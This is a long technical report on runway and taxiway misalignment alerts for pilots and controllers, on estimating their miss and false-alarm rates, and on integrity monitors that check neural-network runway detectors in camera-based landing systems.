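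Pilots would also hear false alarms far less often than controllers at a rate of one in 10,000. A pilot who makes 500 landings a year would hear one about once in 20 years, and would probably learn from colleagues, rather than from experience, to distrust the system. A tower handling 1,000 arrivals a day would get a false alarm every ten days and a genuine alert about every five months, so its controllers would have many chances to learn that the alarm is usually wrong.

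*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* covers 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months. Expert reviewers judged 313 of them false. One cause was a fault in how the system combined aircraft positions from different sensors. The controllers' international federation, IFATCA (2025), reports that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic services to turn off their safety systems completely.

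There is less evidence about surface alarms. *Alarms, alerts, and warnings in air traffic control* identified 370 safety reports from 2015 to 2020 in which controllers mentioned an alarm, alert or warning. ASDE-X or ASSC came up in only 27, compared with 195 for conflict alerts. Controllers file these reports voluntarily, so the counts can't give a false-alarm rate.

### Should the alert go to the pilots or the controller?

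Honeywell, which sells cockpit alerts, argues in its promotional material that alerting pilots directly is the best protection. It says tower technologies can "introduce unnecessary delay and human factors errors" before a warning reaches the crew, but gives no timing data.

In the calculation above, the tower adds four seconds, or about 50 feet of descent. That delay matters a great deal if both alerts start at 250 feet, but a tower alert can start much earlier. If ARV detects an error two miles out, the crew have 51 seconds before they reach the runway and could begin a go-around with 39 seconds left. With a taxiway caution at 250 feet, a crew who took the assumed eight seconds would begin with only about 12 seconds left. How early each system can recognize the error therefore matters more than the tower's delay.

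ATAP may not have such a large head start. AJOT's *FAA Takes Advice It Had Rejected So Jets Don’t Miss Runways* reports that when the NTSB first asked for a taxiway alert in 2011, the maker of ASDE-X estimated that the system could detect a potential taxiway landing at Atlanta from up to 0.75 miles away. An aircraft at that distance would be less than 300 feet up. If ATAP still alerts at about 0.75 miles, the tower chain would start the climb at around the same height as the cockpit caution, or slightly lower.

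Honeywell is on firmer ground about human error. A tower warning depends on a radio frequency that many crews share, and on the right crew hearing the call:

- **Chicago Midway, February 2025:** A controller tried to tell a business jet to stop before a runway, but another aircraft's transmission blocked the call, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report On Midway Near-Collision*. The crew of a Southwest 737 about to land there avoided a collision by going around.
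- **Houston Hobby, October 2023:** The controller noticed a jet taking off without clearance before ASDE-X raised an alert, and repeatedly told the crew to stop, as described in AVweb's *NTSB Report*. The crew did not respond, and the jet hit another one that was landing. Nobody was hurt.

These were runway conflicts, but a controller's warning about a wrong-surface approach would have to go over the same kind of radio channel. It would also depend on the controller deciding to give it. At O'Hare, the controller recognized the error and could have called the crew, but chose not to. An automatic cockpit alert warns the crew without waiting for the controller to decide.

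The NTSB, which unlike Honeywell has no product to sell, also supports direct alerts. After investigating a near-collision at Austin, it wrote that more airports should have surface detection systems, but that a cockpit alert "would also help prevent runway incursions" by warning crews of traffic they might not see. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2024) notes that pilots can act immediately on a direct warning, but cautions that such alerts depend heavily on GPS and current databases. A tower system has other sensors, so an error in the aircraft's GPS position would not necessarily make its alerts wrong.

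The FAA (2020) was much less optimistic about cockpit systems. It predicted that runway awareness and advisory systems, combined with several other safety measures, would reduce wrong-surface landings by 6% in commercial aviation and 7% in general aviation, but did not explain the calculation. It also called the available advisory systems "extremely cost-prohibitive", a claim that is harder to accept because Southwest quickly activated equipment it already had. The FAA's letter also mentions two later misalignments at San Francisco that air traffic control identified and corrected.

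A controller has information that no current cockpit alert can supply. The controller knows which runway the crew were told to use, including any late change, and can see whether another aircraft is waiting on the wrong runway or taking off from the parallel one. The controller can use this to choose between a go-around and a new clearance. The controller can also tell the crew "you appear to be aligned with the wrong runway", whereas a crew who hear a runway name from RAAS must compare it with their clearance themselves.

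If a cockpit caution and a controller's reassurance conflict, the crew should normally trust the caution. At San Francisco, the controller's correct answer reassured a crew who were heading for a taxiway. An unnecessary go-around usually uses some fuel and takes a few minutes.

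## What the recorded saves and misses show

The FAA appears to have published save totals for only one of these alerts. In March 2023 it announced that ATAP, the tower function that warns of arrivals heading for a taxiway, had "helped prevent more than 50" taxiway landings since 2018, as Axios reported. The announcement gave no dates or airports for individual saves. AIN quoted Giovanni Dipierro, a former manager of the FAA's runway safety group, as saying that aircraft ranging from a single-engined Cessna Caravan turboprop to a Boeing 757 had gone around after an ATAP alert.

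The FAA's runway safety plan for 2024 to 2026 credits ATAP with detecting more than 70 potential taxiway landings between 2018 and 2023. The plan doesn't state how many of those aircraft went around or whether the alert was the reason, so the figure doesn't show how many landings ATAP prevented.

The two totals may still describe the same kind of event. Axios also reported eight ATAP alerts in roughly the first ten weeks of 2023. At that pace, about 40 a year, the count would have risen from 50 to 70 in about six months, so the FAA may be counting nearly every genuine alert as a save.

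The early years add little to either total because few airports had ATAP then. It was at 12 airports in late 2020 and 41 by spring 2022, according to Business Aviation Insider's *Dipierro Helping Make Runway Operations Safer* (2022). The FAA finished the upgrades in September 2022. Forty alerts a year across 43 airports is about one per airport, so many of their controllers have probably never had an ATAP alert during a shift.

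### Saves by ARV and cockpit alerts

There is no published total of saves for ARV, the newer tower function that can also warn of the wrong runway. The FAA's page on its surface safety tools gives the number of airports that have ARV but not the number of aircraft it has flagged. One of the few individual cases, from Lincoln, Nebraska, comes from Collins Aerospace, which developed the software.

Cockpit alerts have been on sale since 2004, but there doesn't seem to be a count of their saves either, or a well-documented case of one prompting a crew to correct a wrong-surface approach. This may be due more to how events are reported than to how well the alerts work. A crew who hear the wrong runway name at 700 feet can correct their path or go around, and nobody else may learn why. If the pilots file a report, it usually goes into a confidential safety programme.

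It is also hard to tell how often crews have had cockpit alerts available. The FAA told Congress in 2020 that 89% of US airlines had authorization to use runway awareness and advisory systems, and that crews used them in more than a million taxi operations a month. Those figures include map applications on tablets, which may give no spoken warning, and the usage count covers taxiing rather than approaches. Reuters' *Airport runway close calls spur hopes for wider adoption of cockpit alert* (2025) reports that such alerts sold poorly for most of two decades.

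Reuters also observed a test flight in which Honeywell's newer traffic alert, SURF-A, prompted a Boeing 757 pilot to abandon a landing because a Gulfstream was on the runway. The flight is good evidence that the alert can sound in time, but because Honeywell staged the conflict, it is weaker evidence of how a crew would respond on an ordinary day.

Cockpit alerts may have prevented two taxiway landings at Frankfurt. IFALPA's *Runway Misalignment During Approach* (2025), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, describes crews in September 2018 and July 2023 who were approaching runway 25L when controllers cleared them to side-step to 25C. Both crews lined up with taxiway M, which lies between the two runways, and went around from about 200 feet. That is within the range where Honeywell's "Caution Taxiway" alert sounds, between 250 and 150 feet. But IFALPA doesn't mention an alert,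 and the pilots may well have recognized the taxiway by eye at that height.

Controllers were catching some of these errors without the alarm. At Tokyo Haneda in April 2024, a crew cleared to land on runway 22 approached runway 23 instead. IFALPA credits the controller, who told them to go around, and again mentions no automatic alert. The two later misalignments that controllers corrected at San Francisco also happened before the airport was on the FAA's list of ATAP sites.

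### Why the alerts missed

A miss is a wrong-surface approach that triggered no effective alert. The table sorts the known cases by cause, and some appear more than once because the cockpit and tower alerts failed for different reasons. It also includes two runway conflicts, marked as such, because they show faults that could affect a wrong-surface alert.

| Cause | Case | Why there was no effective alert |
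|---|---|---|
| Not installed | Newark 2006, Atlanta 2009, Seattle 2015 | Towers had no taxiway-arrival alert before 2018 |
| Not installed | King Air taxiway landing, reported in 2017 | The same gap in the tower; cockpit equipment unknown |
| Switched off | United at Pittsburgh, 2022 | The airline had disabled the runway-name call |
| Outside the rule | Air Canada at San Francisco, 2017 | The tower system did not test for taxiway arrivals |
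| Outside the rule | Pittsburgh 2022, Envoy at O'Hare 2024 | ATAP does not test for the wrong runway |
| Poor track or position | San Francisco 2017 | The aircraft left the tower display for 12 seconds |
| Poor track or position | LaGuardia 2026 (runway conflict) | The system could not form a reliable track of the vehicles |
| No effective response | O'Hare 2024 | The controller saw the error but did not tell the crew |
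| No effective response | Houston Hobby 2023 (runway conflict) | The crew did not respond to the controller's calls |

In the King Air case (General Aviation News, 2017), the pilot of the twin-engined turboprop flew a visual approach to runway 32 at dusk, after a controller had asked for an S-turn through the final approach course. The pilot landed on taxiway A and reported to ground control from there. The controller resolved to scan all the runways more carefully. According to the article, a last look at the instruments might have shown the localizer needle fully deflected.

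In most of the wrong-surface cases, no working alert covered the error that occurred. None is a documented example of a suitable alert missing the error despite good tracking data, and in none did people ignore a wrong-surface alert. At O'Hare, the controller noticed the misalignment, and the investigators' reports mention no alarm.

This suggests that installing alerts, enabling them and widening what they test for would help more than refining their calculations. But the cases are not a fair sample, because investigators mostly study landings and very close calls. If ATAP failed to recognize a taxiway approach and the crew corrected course at 500 feet, there would probably be no public record of the failure.

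### How many landings ATAP really prevented

Some crews would have corrected themselves without the alarm, and most of the aircraft that set off ATAP were probably not going to land on the taxiway. The airliner landings on taxiways at Newark, Atlanta and Seattle happened over ten years. Those are only the notable cases, and ATAP also protects smaller aircraft, but 50 prevented landings in under five years would still be a far higher rate.

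If nine in ten of those crews would have gone around anyway, ATAP prevented about five taxiway landings. That would still be a substantial benefit at airports where airliners often queue on taxiways. The count also leaves out the benefit to crews who would have avoided the taxiway anyway but went around earlier because of the alert. Going around at 300 feet is much safer than noticing the mistake at 60 feet.

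A comparison of taxiway landings and low overflights before and after ATAP was introduced at each airport would be more informative. The FAA publishes a similar comparison for its Runway Incursion Mitigation programme, which changes the layout, lighting or markings of troublesome intersections. Incursions fell by an average of 78% at the locations where the programme had finished work. Some of that fall was probably chance, since the FAA chose places with unusually bad records, but the figure does include incursions that happened after the work.

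Even a before-and-after comparison needs care, as San Francisco shows. The FAA told Congress in 2020 that nothing comparable to the Air Canada incident had happened there since. By then it had enlarged the tower system's coverage, but runway construction had also moved to later in the evening, the tower had changed its staffing hours, and controllers had to assign precision instrument approaches at night whenever a runway was closed. Any of these changes could have helped, and such incidents are rare enough that a few years might have passed without one anyway.

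The FAA finished recategorizing wrong-surface events in August 2021 to describe them more accurately, according to its *National Runway Safety Plan 2021-2023*. A change in the national totals around that date may therefore partly reflect the new categories.

### What 50 catches would say about misses

The most favourable reading of the record is that exactly 50 aircraft lined up with taxiways at ATAP airports, that ATAP caught all of them, and that the FAA would have heard about any miss. If ATAP misses a proportion *p* of such approaches, and the approaches are independent, the chance of catching 50 in a row is (1 − *p*)^50.

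The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

ATAP's record of 50 catches and no misses is therefore compatible with missing almost 6% of taxiway approaches, or about one in 17. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of events gives roughly this upper limit. With 70 events and no misses, the limit falls to about 4%. Showing that ATAP misses fewer than 1% would take 299 consecutive catches, or more than seven years of alerts at the early 2023 pace. One miss alongside the 50 catches would raise the limit to about 9%.

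The assumption about reporting matters more than the arithmetic, because the FAA's total includes only approaches that ATAP detected. If ATAP missed ten others and the crews corrected them unaided, the true miss rate would be ten in 60, or 17%, but the published total would be the same.

The calculation also treats all airports alike, although ATAP's task is probably harder where a taxiway is 300 feet from the runway than where it is 600 feet away. The airports average little more than one save each, so the record is almost no help in judging how well ATAP works at any particular one.

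The FAA could look for misses without waiting for reports. Its surface systems already track arrivals, so analysts could search stored tracks for aircraft lined up with a taxiway a mile out, then check whether each one set off an alert. The agency's Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA) tool searches surveillance data in a related way. For aircraft in flight, ARIA examines every pair that comes within 8.33 nautical miles and recalculates a risk score every 2.5 seconds. But the surface version looks for potential collisions, so it might not flag an approach to an empty taxiway.

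The 2021 plan listed an assessment of ASDE-X's effectiveness as still to be done, in response to a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The FAA does not appear to have published a miss rate for ATAP since then. AVweb reported in 2026 that the inspector general of the Department of Transportation had faulted the agency because it does not analyze its data on runway incursions in an integrated way.

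### How few false alerts it takes

The save total also leaves out false alerts and the number of approaches ATAP examined. National traffic figures give an idea of how much these omissions matter. Business Aviation Insider reports over 44 million operations in fiscal year 2021. An operation is one take-off or one landing, so about 22 million were landings.

The FAA counted 1,641 wrong-surface approaches and landings over six and a quarter years, or about 263 a year and one for every 84,000 landings. This is higher than the airline rate given earlier because it includes private flying. The pandemic reduced traffic in 2021, so the rate in a normal year may be somewhat lower.

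Suppose an alerting system monitored every landing and caught all 263 errors. The table shows how the number of false alerts would affect its credibility.

| False alerts per correct approach | False alerts a year | Share of all alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,200 | 11% |
| 1 in 84,000 | 263 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 22 | 92% |

An alert for taxiways alone would need an even lower false-alert rate to be equally credible, because it would have fewer real errors to find.

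Eggert, Howes and colleagues report in *Operational Evaluation of Runway Status Lights* that an earlier runway warning system was deferred because of excessive false alerts. Most came from flaws in the surface radar, which merged separate aircraft into one image and picked up shifting reflections. The FAA and MIT Lincoln Laboratory then concentrated on improving surveillance, mainly by adding multilateration. Even so, Gertz described anomalies at Dallas/Fort Worth that included false tracks and sudden jumps in position.

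The eight alerts in early 2023 may mean that ATAP does much better. If the 43 airports handle a third of US landings, which is only a guess, eight alerts in ten weeks would be about one per 180,000 landings. If that figure included every false alarm, ATAP would give very few of them.

The eight "alerts" may all be genuine, with an unknown number of false and nuisance alerts left out of the count. The FAA's definitions, reprinted by PilotsCafe, use "alert" by itself only for an actual situation and have separate terms for false and nuisance alerts. The FAA could publish a count for each category, along with the number of arrivals monitored.

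### Taxiway saves and wrong-runway errors

ATAP's record covers only a minority of wrong-surface approaches. Wrong-runway approaches made up most of the reports that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team studied. The team warned that its voluntary reports partly reflect how willing people are to file them, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the gap was large. The FAA's best evidence is therefore for an alert against a less common but usually more severe error.

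That evidence does not apply to the wrong-runway alert, even though ARV covers both errors. According to the FAA's 2024 plan, ARV has alert zones as well as the normal zones around the approach courses. ARV sets off the alarm when an aircraft settles into an alert zone. If the aircraft settles into a normal zone instead, ARV checks the flight data to see whether the runway is open and correct for that aircraft.

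A long series of taxiway saves would show that the tracks and zones work, but not that the flight data contains the correct runway assignment. If the FAA publishes ARV saves, it should count taxiway and wrong-runway saves separately and state which airports have the wrong-runway alert.

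## How a map can check a learned runway detector

The alerts described so far check a pilot's choice of runway. Engineers are also developing landing systems that use software to find the runway in camera images. This software can pick the wrong surface too, and a stored map of runways can help catch its mistakes.

### From camera image to aircraft position

A vision-based landing system works out an aircraft's position from the way the runway looks to an onboard camera. It doesn't need an ILS transmitter on the ground, and it could keep working when interference disables satellite navigation. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, describe a design with three stages:

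1. A neural network trained on images of runways finds the runway and draws a box around it.
2. The software crops the image to that box and locates precise features, usually the runway's four corners.
3. A geometric calculation turns the corners into the aircraft's position and attitude (its pitch, roll and heading). This stage doesn't have to use machine learning.

The last stage uses a calculation called Perspective-n-Point. It takes the real coordinates of the corners from a database and searches for the camera position and angle that would make them appear where the network found them. A runway looks longer from higher up, for example, and appears to lean when the camera is off to one side.

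Airbus has tried this on real approaches. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, used more than a million images from onboard cameras, taken by day and night from about 6,000 metres before the runway until touchdown. An image can show up to three runways. For each runway corner, their network also predicts the likely size of its error, so the position calculation can give less weight to a blurred corner. Navigation software then combines the camera's position estimate with data from other sensors, such as the satellite receiver and the ILS.

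These predicted errors are reliable only in conditions like those in the training images. In fog at Charlotte, the network failed in several frames, and its predicted errors did not consistently reveal the failures. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that a safe system needs additional checks, such as integrity checks at the navigation level.

### A correct detection of the wrong runway

In fog, the network misplaces the runway's corners, which is an image recognition error. A parallel runway causes a different error. Suppose an aircraft is cleared to land on 28C at Pittsburgh and the network outlines 28L, precisely and with high confidence. The network has done what it was trained to do, because 28L is a runway. The error occurs when the software then treats the corners of 28L as those of 28C.

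*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a pipeline where this could happen. The software keeps the detection with the highest confidence score and pairs its corners with known runway coordinates. But the score only reflects confidence that the detection is a runway, which could be the wrong one. The features that made 28L easier for the Pittsburgh pilots to see might also give it a higher score.

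If the two runways have the same dimensions, the calculated position is wrong by exactly the distance between them. An aircraft lined up with 28L would appear to be lined up with 28C. An aircraft correctly lined up with 28C would appear to be 1,200 feet to the right of it, and an autopilot relying on the camera would steer left, towards 28L.

Better image recognition can help a little. A network that finds both runways could report which is on the left, and with a sharp enough camera it could read the number and letter painted on the runway once the aircraft is close. But the software still has to be given the cleared runway, because the same image can show the right runway for one crew and the wrong one for another.

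### Projecting the intended runway into the image

A map check runs the position calculation in reverse. Instead of using the detected corners to find the aircraft, it uses the aircraft's measured position to predict where the corners should be:

1. Take the aircraft's position from the satellite receiver, and its pitch, roll and heading from inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration.
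2. Look up the stored coordinates of the intended runway's four corners.
3. Calculate where those corners should appear in the image.
4. Measure how far the detected corners are from the predicted ones.
5. Reject the detection if the difference is larger than ordinary errors can explain.

For the third step, let **X** be the position of a runway corner and **p** the position of the camera. The matrix *R* represents the direction in which the camera is pointing. The corner's position relative to the camera is

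(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *R*(**X** − **p**)

where *x* is the distance to the right, *y* the distance down and *z* the distance ahead. The corner should then appear at the pixel

*u* = *u*₀ + *f x*/*z*, *v* = *v*₀ + *f y*/*z*

where (*u*₀, *v*₀) is the centre of the image and *f* is the camera's focal length, measured in pixels. Dividing by *z* makes distant objects smaller. A camera whose image is 1,024 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees has a focal length of about 887 pixels. A corner 400 feet to the side and one nautical mile ahead would appear 58 pixels from the centre of its image. At three miles it would be only 19 pixels away.

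The four corners give eight differences between detected and predicted coordinates, which form a vector **d**. To decide whether **d** is too large, the software needs the covariance of the expected errors, a matrix that describes how large they are and how they vary together:

*S* = *C* + *J P J*ᵀ

*C* is the covariance of the detector's corner errors, and *P* is the covariance of the errors in measured position and attitude. *J* converts the second kind into pixels. It contains the number of pixels each corner moves for a small change in each position coordinate or angle. The test statistic is

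*T* = **d**ᵀ *S*⁻¹ **d**

With only one measurement, *T* would be the squared difference divided by its expected variance. The matrix version also accounts for errors that move several corners together, such as an error in heading, which moves all four sideways by about the same amount.

If the errors are independent, normally distributed and of the assumed sizes, *T* follows a chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom. Rejecting detections with *T* above 37.3 would then exclude one correct detection in 100,000. A detector that processes 30 images a second examines about 2,300 during the last three miles of an approach at 140 knots, so if the errors were also independent from one image to the next, about 2% of correct approaches would include a false rejection. Satellite and heading errors last for many images, however, so the false rejections would be concentrated in fewer approaches.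 The system could also discard an occasional rejected image and alert the crew only after several in a row.

The check tests the detection, but not the aircraft's path. If the aircraft is lined up with 28L and the network correctly outlines 28C off to the side, the corners match and the detection passes. The camera's position estimate is correct and shows that the aircraft is off course, but some other function has to act on it. The check also depends on the intended runway being right. If that runway comes from a flight plan with a wrong entry, the check will accept the wrong runway, just as Garmin's "Check Runway" alert would not trigger.

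### How far out the check can distinguish two surfaces

Suppose an aircraft is lined up with a taxiway 400 feet to the side of its runway, and the network mistakes the taxiway for the runway. The start of the taxiway and the start of the runway appear 3.8 degrees apart from one nautical mile away, but only 1.3 degrees apart from three nautical miles.

Suppose the satellite position can be wrong by up to 50 feet sideways and the measured heading by up to 1 degree. A 50-foot position error amounts to about 0.5 degrees at one mile but 0.2 degrees at three, while the heading error is 1 degree at any distance. The last two columns of the table show the largest disagreement these errors could cause when the network correctly outlines the runway, and the smallest disagreement they could leave when it outlines the taxiway.

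| Distance to go | Angle between runway and taxiway | Angle from a 50 ft error | Largest disagreement, correct runway | Smallest disagreement, taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 1.3° | 0.2° | 1.2° | 0.1° |
| 2 miles | 1.9° | 0.2° | 1.2° | 0.7° |
| 1.4 miles | 2.7° | 0.3° | 1.3° | 1.4° |
| 1 mile | 3.8° | 0.5° | 1.5° | 2.3° |
| 0.5 miles | 7.5° | 0.9° | 1.9° | 5.6° |

At three miles, a disagreement of 1 degree could come from either surface. The ranges stop overlapping at about 1.4 miles, when the aircraft is roughly 500 feet up and 36 seconds from the runway. At one mile, any threshold between 1.5 and 2.3 degrees would separate the two surfaces. By the same calculation, the check could distinguish parallel runways from about 3 miles out if they are 750 feet apart, and from about 5 miles out if they are 1,200 feet apart.

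This assumes that 50 feet and 1 degree are the largest possible errors. The check performs much worse if they are standard deviations, which real errors often exceed. The combined standard deviation at one mile would be 1.1 degrees, and a threshold that rejected one correct detection in 10,000 would be 4.3 degrees. That is more than the 3.8 degrees between the surfaces, so the check would miss about two-thirds of the taxiway detections. Reducing the standard deviation of the heading error to 0.2 degrees would lower the threshold to 2 degrees and the misses to fewer than one in 1,000. Beyond half a mile, improving the heading helps more than improving the satellite position.

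Using all four corners, as the *T* statistic does, can also improve the check, because a heading error can't produce the lean of a runway seen from one side. The centreline of a surface directly ahead is upright in the image, while that of a runway 400 feet to the side leans at an angle whose tangent is 400 divided by the aircraft's height in feet. Three miles out on a standard 3-degree approach, the aircraft is about 1,000 feet up and the lean is 22 degrees. Turning the camera by 1 degree moves the whole runway across the image but hardly changes its lean, and a 50-foot position error changes the lean by only about 3 degrees.

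At three miles, a runway 10,000 feet long is about 17 pixels tall in a 1,024-pixel image covering 60 degrees. An error of about one pixel in each detected corner adds about 3 degrees of error to the measured lean, which still leaves a clear difference between 22 degrees and upright. A good corner detector could let the check distinguish the surfaces well before 1.4 miles. This geometric estimate would need testing on images of real approaches.

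### Checking the corners against one another

Another check needs no satellite position. It tests whether the stored runway's corners would appear where they were detected from any possible viewpoint. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts this check from Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM), which satellite receivers use to detect a faulty signal. A receiver usually picks up more satellites than it needs to calculate a position, so it can find the position that best fits all the signals and measure the remaining mismatch. A large mismatch suggests that at least one signal is wrong.

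In the landing system, runway corners replace satellites. The software finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four detected corners, uses them to project the stored corners into the image, and compares the projected corners with the detected ones. The comparison accounts for the error the network predicts for each corner, so those predictions must be calibrated, meaning that errors of a given size occur about as often as predicted.

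Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on 10,093 images from the first version of LARD, a public set of runway images, and validated them on 1,261 more. They cropped each image around its runway, so the networks did not have to find it. The version used for the integrity test placed the runway corners with an average error of 0.8 pixels. Its predicted errors were slightly smaller than the real ones, and the team suggests enlarging the predictions by about 20% for a safety-critical system.

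The team then tested the integrity check. On the network's ordinary predictions, the mismatch closely followed the expected chi-squared distribution. To simulate the network misjudging where the runway ended, the team shifted the reference points for the far end by 184 metres. The faulty cases were clearly separated from the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the check can detect a gross error at one end of the runway, but the team did not test a range of smaller errors to find where detection begins to fail.

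A parallel runway is harder because all four corners are wrong together. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors are impossible to detect. A follow-up by Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, shows why. Let *H* describe how the corners move in the image, in units of their expected error, when the aircraft's position and attitude change slightly. The mismatch left after fitting is

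**r** = (*I* − *H H*†)(**v** + **f**)

where *I* is the identity matrix, **v** is ordinary noise, **f** is the fault and *H*† is the matrix that calculates the best-fitting position and attitude. Suppose the fault looks exactly like a change **b** in the aircraft's position, so that **f** = *H***b**. Since *H*†*H* = *I*, its contribution to the mismatch is *H***b** − *H***b** = 0. The fitted position absorbs the whole error. A parallel runway with the same dimensions produces this kind of fault, because it looks just like the intended runway from a different place.

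Counting measurements leads to the same conclusion. Four corners provide eight coordinates, and position and attitude together have six unknowns. If one corner is wrong, the other three provide just enough coordinates to calculate position and attitude, so the test can cover a fault in any single corner. If inertial sensors supply the attitude, only three unknowns remain and the test can cover two faulty corners. It can never cover a fault in all four. Adding points along the runway's edges doesn't help, because they would belong to the wrong runway too.

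Bruvik and colleagues use the test to calculate a protection level, a limit that the position error should almost never exceed, even if a fault goes undetected. In their simulation, the sideways limit was about 2.5 metres when the aircraft was 2 kilometres from the runway and its attitude was supplied. If the network had outlined a matching runway 1,200 feet (366 metres) away, the system could report that same limit while its position was wrong by 366 metres.

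The limit can fail this badly because the calculation assumes that corners fail independently. On that assumption, with the simulation's failure probability of one in 10,000 per corner, all four would fail together only once in 10¹⁶ images. But choosing the wrong runway moves all four corners at once, so the real probability could be far higher. There appears to be no published figure for how often detectors make this mistake. Bruvik and colleagues say that using these limits in operation would require a bound on the detector's real fault rate.

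The corner test could still catch some wrong runways. The simulated 184-metre fault is equivalent to detecting a runway of the same width but a different length, so the test might reject a parallel runway about 600 feet longer or shorter than the intended one. But if length and width differ in the same proportion, the wrong runway fits perfectly from a different distance. With inertial heading, the test could also reject a runway that points in another direction, but it can't distinguish parallel runways of the same length and width.

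### Monitoring conditions, images and the network

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three other runtime monitors, which are functions that check a system's output during operation and can reject it. They applied all three to a small runway-detection network:

- **Operating conditions:** This monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside a cone-shaped region leading to the runway. The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away, no more than 4 degrees to either side and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with its pitch, roll and heading also within limits. The check assumes that position comes from a GPS-like sensor and attitude from an inertial one.
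- **Unfamiliar images:** This one measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of visual detail and number of edges. If any of the four is extreme compared with the training images, it rejects the image.
- **Model behaviour:** The third monitor looks at values in the network's last internal layer. It stores the ranges of values that accompanied correct detections during training and rejects a detection whose values fall outside them.

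The team trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there or drew the box too inaccurately. It was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The table gives each monitor's results as a share of all test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct detections rejected |
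|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three together | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half the errors, considerably more than any one of them caught alone, so they were finding largely different mistakes. But they also rejected 39% of the correct detections. Dario and colleagues say that even on its own, each monitor reduces availability too much for a safety-critical system.

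A second experiment used test images degraded with fog, noise, excess brightness and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The unfamiliar-image monitor reacted strongly to most of them. With medium noise, the network was wrong on 60% of images and the monitor rejected every image. In the heaviest fog, the monitor caught nearly all the errors but also rejected 94% of the correct detections. It did worst on medium frosted blur, where the network was wrong on 38.6% of images and the monitor caught only about one error in six. The model-behaviour monitor caught far fewer of the errors on most of the degraded images.

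### Which monitors would reject a parallel runway?

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 experiment tested a clear image of a parallel runway. Both used the first version of LARD, which Bougacha and colleagues say was limited to airports with one runway. The answers below are therefore inferred from how the monitors work.

The unfamiliar-image monitor would accept the image, because a sunlit approach to parallel runways has ordinary brightness, colour and detail whichever runway the aircraft is cleared to land on. The model-behaviour monitor would probably accept it too. Its stored ranges come from correct runway detections, and the wrong runway should produce similar values inside the network.

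For the operating-conditions monitor, Dario and colleagues define suitable conditions as those in which the aircraft is inside the cone of only one runway. With runways 1,200 feet apart, an aircraft lined up with either is inside both cones until about 2.8 miles out. A monitor that enforced the definition literally would reject every approach until that point, including correct ones. Closer in, the aircraft is inside only the cone of the runway it is lined up with, so the monitor would accept the approach even if that was the wrong runway.

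Engineers could fix this by checking only the intended runway's cone. The monitor would then reject an aircraft lined up with the parallel runway once it was within 2.8 miles. But it would still accept a detection in which the network outlined the neighbouring runway while the aircraft was on the correct path, because it checks the aircraft's position, not the corners of the detected runway.

The table summarizes these cases for two parallel runways with the same dimensions, 1,200 feet apart. The figure for the map check assumes the maximum errors used earlier, 50 feet and 1 degree.

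| Monitor | Aircraft lined up with the wrong runway, network outlines that runway | Aircraft on the correct path, network outlines the wrong runway |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions, only one runway's cone allowed | Accepts within 2.8 miles | Accepts within 2.8 miles |
| Operating conditions, intended runway's cone | Rejects within 2.8 miles | Accepts |
| Unfamiliar images | Accepts | Accepts |
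| Model behaviour | Probably accepts | Probably accepts |
| Corner consistency (RAIM) | Accepts | Accepts |
| Map check | Rejects within about 5 miles | Rejects within about 5 miles |

The map check does well here because only it compares the detected corners with a position measured by other means. The other monitors would still be needed. In fog without satellite positioning, for instance, the map check could not run, but the corner-consistency test could still reveal a misplaced corner.

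### Testing the map check

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a landing system designed at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. The system's health monitor checks whether the runway its network has found is the expected one, and the system also compares the camera's position estimate with ILS and with combined satellite and inertial navigation. But the paper's evaluation estimated how often the network failed to detect a runway at different distances and approach angles, so it can't show how well the expected-runway check would work.

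Nobody appears to have published a test of a map check on parallel runways, but researchers now have better tools for one. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that produces continuous approaches with camera images and inertial measurements. It can project the runway's known features into each image from the aircraft's true position and measure how far the detected features are from them. The map check uses nearly the same calculation, but with a measured position, since that is all a real aircraft has. The simulator's measurements could supply the detector-error covariance *C* for different weather and lighting, although the simulator is not itself a monitor. It can also introduce sensor errors and mistakes in the stored runway information.

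LARD 2.0 provides the parallel runways, with about 110,000 synthetic images covering 260 major airports, many of which have more than one runway. Airports with at least two runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues. For each image, the dataset labels every visible runway whose approach cone contains the aircraft. The cone extends 3 degrees to either side, so if two runways are 750 feet apart, an aircraft lined up with one is also inside the other's cone between 6,000 and about 4,400 metres out. In that range, a network that outlines either runway is correct by the dataset's labels.

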